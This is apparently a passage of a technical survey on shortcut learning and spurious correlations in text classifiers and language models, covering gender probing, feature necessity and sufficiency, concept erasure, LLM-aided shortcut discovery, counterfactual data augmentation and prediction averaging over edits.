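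Real biographies have the same overlap. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa on the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected, then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict gender from the model's representations. As De-Arteaga and colleagues had found with other classifiers, gender could still be predicted after names and gendered words were deleted, though the probe's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 68.8%. In the edited texts, the words that best indicated a woman included "nurse", and those for a man included "software", "computer" and "security". Among nurses alone, "midwife" indicated a woman and "emergency" a man.

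Deleting words also did little to reduce the gender gap in the predictions. For each occupation, Orgad and colleagues took the difference between the shares of men and women whose occupation the model predicted correctly, then added up these differences. Deleting the gendered words lowered the total from 2.39 to 2.02. Discarding biographies until every occupation had as many women as men lowered it further, to 1.60, without reducing accuracy. But the representations of the model trained on the balanced data still contained information about gender, and retraining only its last layer brought the total back up to 2.16.

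Style is even harder to mask, because it can involve every word. Zhou and colleagues had a language model rewrite reviews in formal or casual English. "Great balance", from a beer review, became "The beer exhibits remarkable equilibrium on the palate". The words "remarkable equilibrium" make the sentence formal and also express the praise. When formal reviews had high ratings in training and low ones in the test, BERT's accuracy on business reviews was 41.5%, compared with 60.8% when the pattern stayed the same.

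Another of their experiments suggests that a model can learn a category of words as a shortcut. They added a sentence to each review saying where it was written. Highly rated reviews tended to name a country and poorly rated ones a city. The test used countries and cities that never appeared in training, yet reversing the pattern still lowered BERT's accuracy from 65.0% to 38.1%. A list of the place names in the training data would have included none of the names that misled the model.

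### Features that the correct answer needs

Even a shortcut that is easy to locate may be wrong to mask. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate features that never matter to the label from features that matter only in combination with others. They use two quantities from the theory of causation, the *probability of necessity* (PN) and the *probability of sufficiency* (PS):

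PN = P( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, Y = y )
PS = P( Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, Y ≠ y )

X is a feature of the text, x is a value of it (such as "the word 'not' is present"), and Y is the correct label. Y(X = x) is the label the text would have if someone set the feature to x and changed nothing else. PN is the probability that a text with the feature and label y would lose that label if the feature changed. PS is the probability that a text with neither the feature nor the label would gain the label if someone added the feature. Both are averages over contexts and concern the correct label rather than a model's prediction.

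In "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", the director's name has zero probability of being necessary for the positive label and zero probability of being sufficient for it. The review stays positive with any other name, and adding "Spielberg" to a negative review does not make it positive. Joshi, Pan and He call such a feature *irrelevant*.

One example of a *necessary* feature comes from natural language inference. The first sentence says that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, and the second, "The differential will not grow", contradicts it. Replacing "not" with "soon", "surely", "also" or "probably" removes the contradiction, but replacing it with "never" keeps it. Four of the five replacements remove the contradiction, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 4/5, or 0.8. But "not" is not sufficient for a contradiction. If the sentences are "A man is asleep" and "The man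 is tired", adding "not" to the second leaves it neither implied nor contradicted by the first.

Word overlap is necessary in the same way. "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "actor" with "teacher", "paid" with "liked", or "doctor" with "guard" in the second sentence lowers the overlap and removes the implication.

To estimate PN, Joshi, Pan and He used a language model to replace the feature in 20 examples, then labelled the results themselves. They obtained 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for punctuation. The first two figures have standard errors of about 0.1, but the contrast with punctuation is clear. They assumed PS was low for all three features without estimating it. For negation, it may be moderate. Adding "not" to a sentence that follows from another usually produces a contradiction, so if half of the non-contradictory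 pairs are implications, PS could be near 0.5.

Whether a word is relevant or necessary depends on the context. "Titanic" is irrelevant in most film reviews, but not in one that says a film is on a similar level to *Titanic*. The word "not" is unnecessary for recognising a contradiction if the first sentence says that a woman was happy and the second says that she angrily remarked, "This will not work!" A mask could mark the same word differently in different examples, but someone would have to judge the word in each one.

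Masking a necessary feature trains the model to ignore information it needs. Robustness-based training with "not" masked would push the model to give the same answer for "The differential will not grow" and "The differential will soon grow", though their correct labels differ. A model that fully met this objective would get at least one of them wrong. The model should learn to use "not" together with the rest of the text, which a mask cannot express.

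The word "not" correlates with contradiction partly because of its meaning and partly because the paid workers who wrote the sentence pairs often produced a contradiction by negating the original sentence. This makes the problem worse, because training should remove only the influence of the workers' habit.

### How to test reliance on a necessary feature

A tester can change an irrelevant feature and see whether the prediction changes. Changing a necessary feature should often change the prediction, so the tester has to keep the feature and vary the context. Varying the context introduces new difficulties that may affect the score. Joshi, Pan and He demonstrated this with two tests of word overlap. One was HANS, whose misleading pairs often involve passive sentences. The other used ordinary pairs from MNLI in which more than 80% of the second sentence's words occur in the first. The table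 gives accuracy in percent on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first and on pairs where it does not.

| Model | MNLI pairs, follows / does not | HANS, follows / does not |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 96.4 / 82.5 | 99.2 / 12.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 97.1 / 93.6 | 99.9 / 56.2 |

RoBERTa-large seems almost free of the shortcut in one test and heavily dependent on it in the other. It may fail on HANS partly because some constructions are rare in its training data, so the score does not measure only its reliance on overlap.

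### Balancing the data

Balancing removes the correlation between a feature and the label by discarding examples. Joshi, Pan and He compared its effects on an irrelevant feature and a necessary one, using RoBERTa-large and MNLI. The necessary feature was word overlap, and the irrelevant one was "!!" at the end of the second sentence. They added "!!" to a quarter of the examples, 90% of which had the label "neutral".

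For each feature, they formed two groups of examples, one with the feature and one without, and made the labels equally common within each group. They then trained a model on one group and tested it on the other. For punctuation, the model did about equally well on both groups. But a model trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially when the second sentence followed from the first.

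One explanation for the difference between high-overlap and low-overlap pairs is that they require different knowledge. High-overlap pairs often depend on synonyms, such as "the whole week" and "the entire week", while low-overlap pairs may depend on facts, such as that northern Canada is cold. A model trained on one kind has therefore not learned what the other requires, even if overlap and label are uncorrelated.

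The comparison is not an entirely fair test of balancing, because in practice a balanced training set would contain both groups. The punctuation groups also differ only by two added characters, while the overlap groups contain different kinds of problem. The drop in accuracy may therefore occur because unfamiliar problems are harder, whether or not overlap is necessary to the label.

### Erasing the feature from the representation

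If a feature is spread over many words, it might be easier to remove after the model has combined them into a single vector. *Iterative null-space projection*, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, does this for features that a linear classifier can detect:

1. Collect the model's vectors for many texts, with the feature's value for each.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the feature from the vectors. For a feature with two values, the classifier amounts to one direction w.
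3. Remove each vector's component along w by replacing x with x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w.
4. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors and repeat, until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the commonest value.

For example, let w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1). Then w·x = 2 and w·w = 1, so x′ = (2, 1) − 2 · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Since w·x′ = 0, the classifier gets no information from x′. The vectors that satisfy w·x = 0 form the classifier's *null space*, which gives the method its name. The method must repeat this step because other directions may also indicate the feature, and each round removes one dimension from the vectors.

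Ravfogel and colleagues tried to remove gender information from word embeddings in repeated rounds. At first, a linear classifier could perfectly separate words associated with men from words associated with women. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, about the same as guessing. A small neural network could still separate them with 85.0% accuracy, because the method removes only what a linear classifier can use. Later researchers looked for less destructive ways to erase a concept. For instance, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) achieved similar protection against linear classifiers with a single projection.

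Joshi, Pan and He trained RoBERTa-large, whose vectors have 1,024 dimensions, on balanced data and then applied the iterative method to it. Erasing punctuation hardly affected its accuracy on the inference task. Erasing word overlap took about 300 rounds, and by then accuracy had dropped sharply on high-overlap pairs in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. Average accuracy over all pairs fell less. When they erased negation, accuracy stayed high for longer and then fell suddenly.

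They conclude that removing a necessary feature also removes the features built from it. However, 300 rounds remove 300 dimensions, and losing so much of the vector may cause some of the damage. They did not compare this with removing 300 random directions, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

### Why a combined feature dies with its parts

Joshi, Pan and He also built two artificial tasks in which the role of each feature is known exactly. Each input is a sequence of ten symbols from a vocabulary of about a thousand. In one task, the label is 1 if the first two symbols match, regardless of whether the symbol "2" occurs. In the other, the label is 1 if either the first two symbols match or a "2" occurs, but not both. This combination is called *exclusive or*, or XOR.

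| First two symbols match | "2" occurs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 1 |
| no | yes | 1 |
| yes | yes | 0 |
| no | no | 0 |

If the four cases are equally common, half of the sequences with a "2" have label 1, so the symbol is uncorrelated with the label. But it is necessary, since adding or removing it always changes the label. If a mask hides it, both labels are equally likely whether or not the first symbols match, so the best possible accuracy drops from 100% to 50%.

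The damage depends on where the erasure happens. If the network has already computed the XOR and stored it separately, a later layer could erase the "2" and keep the answer, because in balanced data the XOR is independent of whether a "2" occurred. But other combinations are correlated with their parts. If "not" and "good" each occur independently in half of the texts, "not" occurs in every text that contains both words and in only a third of the others. Erasing all trace of "not" must then damage the feature that represents both words occurring together, even after the network has computed it.

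The researchers trained small recurrent networks on both tasks, varying how strongly "2" correlated with the label. Weakening the correlation made "2" harder to detect in the network's representations when it was irrelevant to the task, but when the task required it, "2" stayed easy to detect even with no correlation.

They repeated the measurement on RoBERTa-large with several training methods. The measure is *compression*, how many times shorter a description of the feature's values becomes with the help of the model's representations. Higher compression means the feature is easier to detect. The last two methods in the table focus training on examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong.

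| Training method | Punctuation | Word overlap | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 47.6 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Balanced data | 10.2 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Worst-group loss | 14.7 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| Product of experts | 42.9 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Debiased focal loss | 48.5 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

None of the methods made overlap or negation harder to detect. This fits the theory, since a model that uses "not" correctly has to represent it. The punctuation results fit less clearly. Balancing and the worst-group loss greatly reduced its compression, but the other two methods hardly changed it, although "!!" was just as irrelevant. Even with balanced data, a probe detected "!!" with 97.7% accuracy.

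A feature's presence in the representations is thus poor evidence that the model misuses it. But Orgad and colleagues' result is a reason for caution even when a model hardly uses a feature, because the model may start using it again after a little retraining.

### What should "spurious" mean?

Researchers disagree about which correlations training should remove. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the broadest view. They argue that in a task that tests the understanding of language, no single word should give any information about the label. With two labels, this means

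p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every word xᵢ

Under this definition, even the correlation between "amazing" and a positive review is spurious. The word can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, and a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues accept that the correlation is useful to someone who only wants to classify ordinary film reviews, but they are concerned with whether a machine understands how language expresses opinions.

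They also explain why large datasets violate the condition. Suppose that people who compile a dataset discard an example with probability r whenever a certain word appears with an unexpected label. Among the remaining examples with the word, the share with the expected label is

p = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.1, p is 0.526. In 100 examples, the difference from 0.5 is about half a standard error, which looks like chance. In 10,000 examples, it is more than five standard errors. Collecting more data in the same way therefore makes more correlations detectable without weakening any of them.

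Gardner and colleagues tested the 28,000 words in a well-known inference dataset and found many significant correlations between words and labels, even for ordinary words such as "for", "to" and "near". A model trained on that dataset had learned these correlations. Given a single word and no other text, it assigned the associated label a probability 8 to 15 points higher for strongly correlated words than for weakly correlated ones.

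Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a person's judgement that some property Z should not matter. A model f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

where X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had had the value z. If Z is the cuisine, for example, a model should give the same rating to "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food". The definition compares whole texts, so nobody has to say which words convey Z. But someone has to know what the other text would have been, which is why later methods rely on edited texts.

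Without such pairs, Veitch and colleagues use statistical conditions that an invariant model must satisfy. The right condition depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. Suppose 80% of reviews of romantic films are positive, but only 40% of reviews of horror films are. One possible condition is that predictions must be independent of genre. A perfectly accurate model would fail this condition, since it would call 80% of the romance reviews positive but only 40% of the horror reviews. Another is that predictions must be independent of genre among reviews with the same true rating, which the perfect model would satisfy.

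For star ratings, where the writer's opinion shapes the text, the condition within each rating is correct. The overall condition can be correct when the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful. A model trained to meet the wrong condition may discard useful information, and even meeting the right one does not guarantee invariance. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the same definition to reward models for large language models, treating answer length as the property that should not matter.

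Neither of the two definitions implies the other, as Eisenstein (2022) shows in *Informativeness and Invariance* with a small artificial grammar for restaurant reviews. In one example, 75% of pizza reviews are positive and 75% of sushi reviews are negative. Changing "pizza" to "sushi" in a review doesn't change its sentiment, so the label is invariant to the dish. But "pizza" still predicts a positive review, which violates Gardner and colleagues' condition.

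For the reverse case, let four kinds of review be equally common:

| Review | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| The pizza is delicious | positive |
| The pizza isn't disappointing | positive |
| The pizza is disappointing | negative |
| The pizza isn't delicious | negative |

No single word here predicts the sentiment, so Gardner and colleagues' condition holds. Yet changing "isn't" to "is" always reverses the sentiment. The XOR task has the same structure. Any imbalance in how often people use negation would break the condition, so Eisenstein expects real language almost never to satisfy it. He recommends concentrating on words that predict the label but could be changed without altering it, such as "pizza" in the first case. Identifying them requires knowledge of the task, because the correlations alone do not distinguish "pizza" from "delicious".

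Joshi, Pan and He object that neither definition fits necessary features. A good model should depend on the word "not", even though it may be more common with one label. Making the model invariant to it would be a mistake, because the correct label changes with it.

The objection is only partly fair to either paper. Gardner and colleagues' condition describes a dataset, and the XOR task satisfies it while "2" remains necessary, so balanced data need not teach a model to ignore a necessary word. Veitch and colleagues let the analyst choose Z, so the analyst need not choose negation. They also define a special case, a *purely spurious* association, in which the part of the text that Z does not affect would be enough to predict the label. The objection applies fully to anyone who finds a suspicious correlation and then demands invariance without checking whether the label needs the feature.

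Joshi, Pan and He's definition has weaknesses too. They define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, and admit that this makes almost every feature somewhat spurious, because context can nearly always override it. Estimating PN and PS also requires people to label edited texts, and the definition doesn't provide a way to train a model to use a necessary feature properly.

### Tests on recent models

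Joshi, Pan and He hoped that large language models would handle necessary features better, because they have learned many constructions, such as double negation, that are rare in a single dataset. No one appears to have repeated their balancing and erasure experiments on a large model from 2025 or 2026, but several newer studies test parts of the distinction.

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) measured necessity and sufficiency in eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models. In one task, the models matched clients with financial advisers, using 18 facts about each client. A fact's necessity score was how often changing it changed the model's choice. Its sufficiency score was how often the model made the same choice with the other 17 facts hidden. For the three facts that a model named as most important, the rankings by necessity and by sufficiency agreed only weakly,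 with correlations between 0.18 and 0.35. But these scores describe the models' decisions, whereas PN and PS describe the correct label. A shortcut would be a fact that is necessary to the model's choice but irrelevant to the right answer. The study did not define right answers, so it could not identify shortcuts.

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) presents 16,000 questions, half of which require a model to treat social groups differently and half of which require equal treatment. In one question, a shop bans headwear at work, and the model must choose which item the shop may forbid a job applicant to wear. The correct answer is a baseball cap rather than a hijab, because American law protects religious dress. A model that ignored religion could not work this out. Of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models, 32 treated any difference between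 groups as a fault. Wang and colleagues tested ten models and found that existing methods for reducing bias could make models worse at recognising legitimate differences.

A wrong answer to a factual question may also come from a lack of legal knowledge, so *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) left these questions out and tested ten Llama, Gemma and Qwen models only on questions that depend on values.

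In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, the closest test of training, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's gender or race. They used a language model to sort the pairs under rules developed with experts. In 1,737 pairs the difference should not affect the answer, as in a request for cooking instructions. In 379 it should, as in a request for notable female or male film-makers. In the other 466, either approach is acceptable. Because gender is irrelevant to one request and necessary to another, the label applies to the pair of prompts rather than to any word.

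Reinforcement learning with a reward model made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers more helpful, but also made them differ more between groups. The reward model was part of the cause. It gave identical answers a higher score when the prompt described a man rather than a woman in 73.8% of comparisons, and a white rather than a black person in 69.0%.

Demir and colleagues tried four remedies, applying them only to pairs of prompts whose difference should not matter. One penalised differences between the model's next-token probabilities under the two prompts, much as divergence-based regularisation does for classifiers. It worked well on multiple-choice and yes/no tests, but in longer answers the model inserted irrelevant remarks about the person's group. The most successful remedy compared the quality of the answers instead of their wording. It took the answers to one prompt, swapped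 their gender or race words, and scored them as answers to the other prompt. It then penalised any difference between these scores and those of the other prompt's own answers.

When the training data also included pairs where the difference should matter, this remedy preserved answer quality on those pairs, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it. None of the four remedies fully prevented bias from growing. The study covers only explicit mentions of two attributes, so it does not show what would happen with a biography in which "midwife" and "maternity" are the only signs of gender.

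## How can a semantic shortcut be specified without marking words?

Nobody can mark every word that conveys a person's gender, but a developer can describe the shortcut in a sentence, write a program that detects it, or produce two versions of a text that differ only in the person's gender. The developer first has to find out which features the model wrongly relies on, then convey this to the model in a form that changes its predictions. Large language models now help with both tasks.

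Withholding part of the input can reveal that a dataset contains a shortcut, although not which one. Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained ELECTRA-Small, a model related to BERT, on natural language inference, where the task is to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first. The model was 89.4% accurate with both sentences and 61.6% accurate with only the second. Guessing would be 33.3% accurate, and nobody can judge whether the second sentence follows without reading the first, so the second sentences must contain clues to the label. This result does not prove that a model given both sentences uses those clues.

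### Patterns written as programs

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the rest of the search for text classifiers. Their method has five steps:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false for any text. One such test checks whether the second sentence contains any of 21 negative words, such as "not", "never" and "don't".
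2. Qwen3-32B, a model from another developer, checks whether each test matches its description, and GPT-4o repairs the faulty ones. Software then merges near-duplicates.
3. Software runs every test on the examples. It keeps a pattern only if the pattern is associated with a label in 70% of the data and again in the remaining 30%, and then selects the ten highest-scoring patterns.
4. The trained classifier labels examples in which the pattern points to the wrong answer. If it chooses that answer no more often than when the pattern is absent, the method drops the pattern.
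5. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The Python test confirms the removal, and Qwen3-32B judges the label of the new text without seeing the old label. The pattern counts as exploited if the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

The third step measures association by the *odds ratio*, which divides the odds of a label when the pattern is present by the odds when it is absent. In MNLI, 53% of the pairs with a negative word in the second sentence are contradictions, compared with about 28% of the others. The odds of contradiction are therefore 0.53/0.47 = 1.13 with a negative word and 0.28/0.72 = 0.39 without one, so the odds ratio is about 2.9.

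On MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, of which 172 remained after the second step. The table gives five of the final ten.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Fall in BERT's probability (points) | Exploited by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | follows | 3.5 | 15.0 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | neither | 3.3 | 11.1 | BERT, RoBERTa |
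| Negative word in the second sentence | contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the first sentence, "no" or "none" in the second | contradiction | 5.4 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 | neither |

BERT exploited nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six. Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a model does not always use a strong correlation in the data. That is true in general, but this pattern is weak evidence for it, because BERT's probability fell almost as much as it did for negative words. The fall missed statistical significance with only 27 edited examples, compared with 421 for negative words.

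The falls in probability may also overstate reliance on the patterns. When a person checked 50 of the edited sentence pairs, five no longer clearly had their original label. If one edit in ten changes the correct label, even a perfect classifier's average probability for the original label will fall by up to ten percentage points. Changed labels can't explain all of the falls, because RoBERTa's probabilities barely changed on the same edits for three patterns that BERT exploited.

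Passing the Python test also doesn't guarantee that the meaning is gone. In an example from the paper, GPT-4o rewrote a sentence to remove its negation, replacing "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". Both replacements are still negative, but the list of 21 words includes "can't" and not "cannot".

### What the search finds and misses

The editing step can keep the method from treating real evidence as a shortcut. In film reviews, words such as "superb" and "excellent" were strongly associated with the rating. But when GPT-4o removed them and kept the opinion, BERT's probabilities changed by less than one point on average, and none of the 13 patterns with enough examples to test counted as exploited.

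The method worked less well on CivilComments, a collection of online comments that a model must sort into toxic and harmless. Both classifiers exploited all ten selected patterns. Most concerned race, religion or sexual orientation, which are well-known shortcuts in this task. But the pattern with the largest effect was the presence of words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points, yet an insult is usually good evidence that a comment is toxic. The method can show that a classifier depends on a feature, but a person still has to decide whether the classifier should depend on it.

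The search also missed gender. The selected patterns contained words for six of the eight identity groups that have human labels in CivilComments, but not for "male" or "female". A more basic limitation is that a line of Python can't recognise a topic, a style or an implied meaning. It could list words such as "midwife" and "maternity", but then someone would again be marking words.

Software can use the patterns to sort the whole dataset into groups for training, replacing human group labels. Ravuru and Srivastava did this with *deep feature reweighting*, a method that retrains only a network's last layer on equally sized groups. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% for BERT with human labels. Groups based on a screened list of single words reached 68.2%, so the more complicated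 patterns seem to have helped. But with product-of-experts training, an unscreened list of single words did better than the patterns, at 69.3% compared with 66.0%.

On the inference task, the best training method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%. A complete search on MNLI, including the edits, cost less than ten dollars in language model fees.

### Concepts instead of patterns

A language model can also add a concept to a text or remove it from a description alone, without a program that defines the concept. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, use this to look for concepts that influence a large language model's decisions without appearing in its written reasoning. A helper model reads 30 inputs, such as loan applications, and suggests concepts that might affect the decision. For each concept, it writes an instruction for making the concept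 more prominent and another for removing it. The tested model then decides on both versions of up to 2,500 inputs. The size of the effect is

Δ = share accepted with the concept − share accepted without it

A statistical test compares the number of inputs for which the decision changed in each direction. To count as a hidden bias, the concept must also be absent from the model's stated reasons for at least 70% of those inputs.

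In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applications 3.7 percentage points more often when they mentioned that the applicant belonged to a minority religion. It gave religion as a reason in 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, chose to interview candidates 4.0 percentage points more often when they had better Spanish. Across seven models and three kinds of decision, the search also found the effects of gender and race that earlier researchers had tested by hand. Some of the effects it found were new, such as that of the writing's formality, a matter of style that Python tests for single words would not capture.

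Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect, justified or not. For example, good Spanish may be a sound reason to interview someone for some jobs. Their condition about stated reasons suits their purpose but would exclude a shortcut that a model openly cites. Some of the reported effects may not be real, since a third have 95% confidence intervals that include zero.

### Judging explanations against a written description

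Work on images suggests how annotation might be automated. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (CVPR 2026), Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues ask an expert for one written description per class instead of one mask per image. For each selected training image, software finds the pixels that raised the classifier's score and groups them into a few regions. GPT-4o receives the image, the regions and the class description, and reasons about whether each region is relevant. A second prompt turns its assessment into a yes or no. The rejected regions form the mask, and the classifier trains with Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty.

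To save money, the method annotates only the images the classifier is most confident about, on the assumption that shortcuts make a classifier confident. In a set of knee X-rays where hospital tags were common on healthy knees and rare on arthritic ones, 56% of the images chosen this way had a tag, compared with 25% of randomly chosen images.

The judge's quality mattered. In the table, verdict accuracy is the share of rejected regions that contained part of a tag.

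| Judge | Verdict accuracy | Gain in worst-group accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 |

Verdict accuracy does not count tags the judge overlooked, so masks could be incomplete even at 100% accuracy. In a user study, 18 people with data science experience agreed with GPT-4o's choice of regions in 88% of cases.

A judge like this could also take a text, the words that influenced a classifier, and a sentence such as "the person's gender is irrelevant". That would remove most of the annotation work. But its output would still be a mask, which would have to mark "midwife" as either relevant or irrelevant, even though the word can convey both occupation and gender. Koebler and colleagues acknowledge the corresponding limitation for images, where core and spurious features are not always in separate parts of the image.

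### Edited texts as training data

A counterfactual edit avoids this limitation because it specifies the shortcut with a pair of whole texts, so nobody has to list the words that convey it. *Counterfactual data augmentation* adds the edited text to the training data with the original's label. Suppose a dataset contains biographies of 100 attorneys, 95 of them men, and 100 paralegals, 95 of them women. Adding a copy of each biography with the gender changed gives 100 men and 100 women in each occupation, so the explicit signs of gender no longer predict the label.

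An edit can also change the label and keep the suspicious feature. According to Ravuru and Srivastava, Jaimes found two-word phrases strongly associated with a label, then had a language model rewrite the first sentence of each pair to change the label, leaving the phrase in the second sentence. This suits necessary features such as "not", because the model being trained learns that the word's effect depends on the other sentence instead of learning to ignore the word.

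*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) combines both ideas for reward models without needing a list of shortcuts. A language model lists the qualities that should matter in an answer, such as factual accuracy or relevance, then rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one of these qualities. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. A rewrite that improves clarity may also change the length, so this training alone could reinforce a preference for length. To counter this, the researchers also attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and train the reward model to give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, since neither addresses the question.

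The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, by up to 5.4%, with the largest gains in the safety category. But it may leave some shortcuts in place, because a reward model could learn to call a tie whenever both answers are irrelevant and still prefer the longer one when both are relevant.

### Averaging predictions over edits

Matton and colleagues use edits after training, when someone wants a prediction from a model that already relies on a shortcut. An editor produces one version of the text for each value of the shortcut, and the model makes a prediction for each version. The final answer is the weighted average

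f(x) = Σₛ wₛ · M(τ(x, s))

where τ(x, s) is text x with the shortcut set to value s, M is the model's predicted probability of label 1, and the weights wₛ add up to 1. The method needs no labelled data, and with fixed weights it needs no access to the model's parameters or its probabilities for the text. If the weights don't depend on the shortcut value in the original text, neither does the answer.

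The best weights follow from assumptions about how the data are generated. The label Y determines the relevant content C of a text. For a biography, Y is the occupation, C is the description of the person's work, and the shortcut S is gender. S may be correlated with Y, but C and S are independent among people with the same occupation. Only the correlation between S and Y changes between training and use. The goal is then to estimate the probability of the label given the relevant content alone, f\*(x) = P(Y = 1 | C).

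A model that has learned the training data perfectly also uses the shortcut. By Bayes' rule, its odds on an edited text are

odds of M(τ(x, s)) = odds of f\*(x) × P(S = s | Y = 1) / P(S = s | Y = 0)

Suppose label 1 is "paralegal", 95% of the paralegals in the training data are women, and 95% of the attorneys are men. Suppose also that the work described in a biography, taken alone, gives a 0.8 probability that the person is a paralegal. The odds from the work are then 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the biography describes a man, the model's odds are 4 × 0.05/0.95 = 0.21, a probability of 0.174. If the same biography describes a woman, the model's odds are 4 × 0.95/0.05 = 76, a probability of 0.987.

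Equal weights give (0.174 + 0.987)/2 = 0.58, which is too low. The optimal weight for each value is its probability in the training data given the relevant content, P(S = s | C). Among people whose work looks like this, the share of men is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.23, and the share of women is 0.77. The weighted average is

0.23 × 0.174 + 0.77 × 0.987 = 0.80

This is correct because averaging over men and women, weighted by how often each occurred with this content, gives the probability conditional on the content alone.

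The next table repeats the calculation for three biographies.

| Probability from the work alone | Prediction as a man | Prediction as a woman | Equal weights | Optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.950 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.174 | 0.987 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.500 | 0.997 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

Equal weights pull the predictions towards 0.5 but keep the biographies in the right order. Any fixed weights keep this order, because stronger evidence from the work raises the prediction for each version of the text, and so raises their average. Fixed weights therefore give the best possible AUROC (the ranking score that the chest X-ray studies call AUC), but the probabilities are not *calibrated*. More than 58% of the biographies with an average of 0.58 would belong to paralegals. This matters if a decision depends on the probability itself, such as calling someone a paralegal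 only if it is above 0.7.

### Estimating the weights

The optimal weights depend on training data that the user may not have, so Matton and colleagues estimate them from the language model's probability of generating each edited text. If the model has learned that few men do this kind of work, it should assign the male version a lower probability.

This works only if the model's text probabilities match the training data and the two versions differ in probability only because of the shortcut. The second condition is easily violated because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. One awkward word with a probability of 0.01, where a natural one would have 0.1, divides that version's probability by ten.

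The researchers therefore use three checks that need no labels. They switch to equal weights if the shortcut has little effect on the predictions, if nearly all the weight usually goes to the same shortcut value, or if the weights do not vary with the content as the theory predicts.

### Results on six models

Matton and colleagues tested six open models from the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In the occupation task, the models distinguished attorneys from paralegals. In the maths task, they judged whether a solution was correct, and the shortcut was a sentence at the end in which the user called the solution correct or incorrect, or expressed uncertainty. In the fine-tuning data, 95% of the attorneys were men, and the user called 95% of the incorrect solutions incorrect. The test data reversed both correlations.

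The table gives AUROC, averaged over the six models. Fine-tuning on "all tokens" trained the models to predict the text as well as the label. The column for selected weights gives results for the method with its three checks.

| Task and fine-tuning | No edits | Equal weights | Estimated weights | Selected weights | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, all tokens | 0.271 | 0.913 | 0.930 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
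| Occupation, label only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.814 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Occupation, none | 0.762 | 0.792 | 0.793 | 0.792 | – |
| Maths, all tokens | 0.062 | 0.700 | 0.745 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Maths, label only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.654 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Maths, none | 0.113 | 0.609 | 0.621 | 0.609 | – |

For the fine-tuned occupation models, averaging over edits did nearly as well as retraining on balanced data. Estimated weights worked better than equal weights after training on all tokens, but worse after training on labels only. This is what the theory would suggest, since only training on all tokens teaches a model how probable the texts are. Estimated weights also improved calibration on occupations, with an average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies of 0.051, compared with 0.176 for equal weights.

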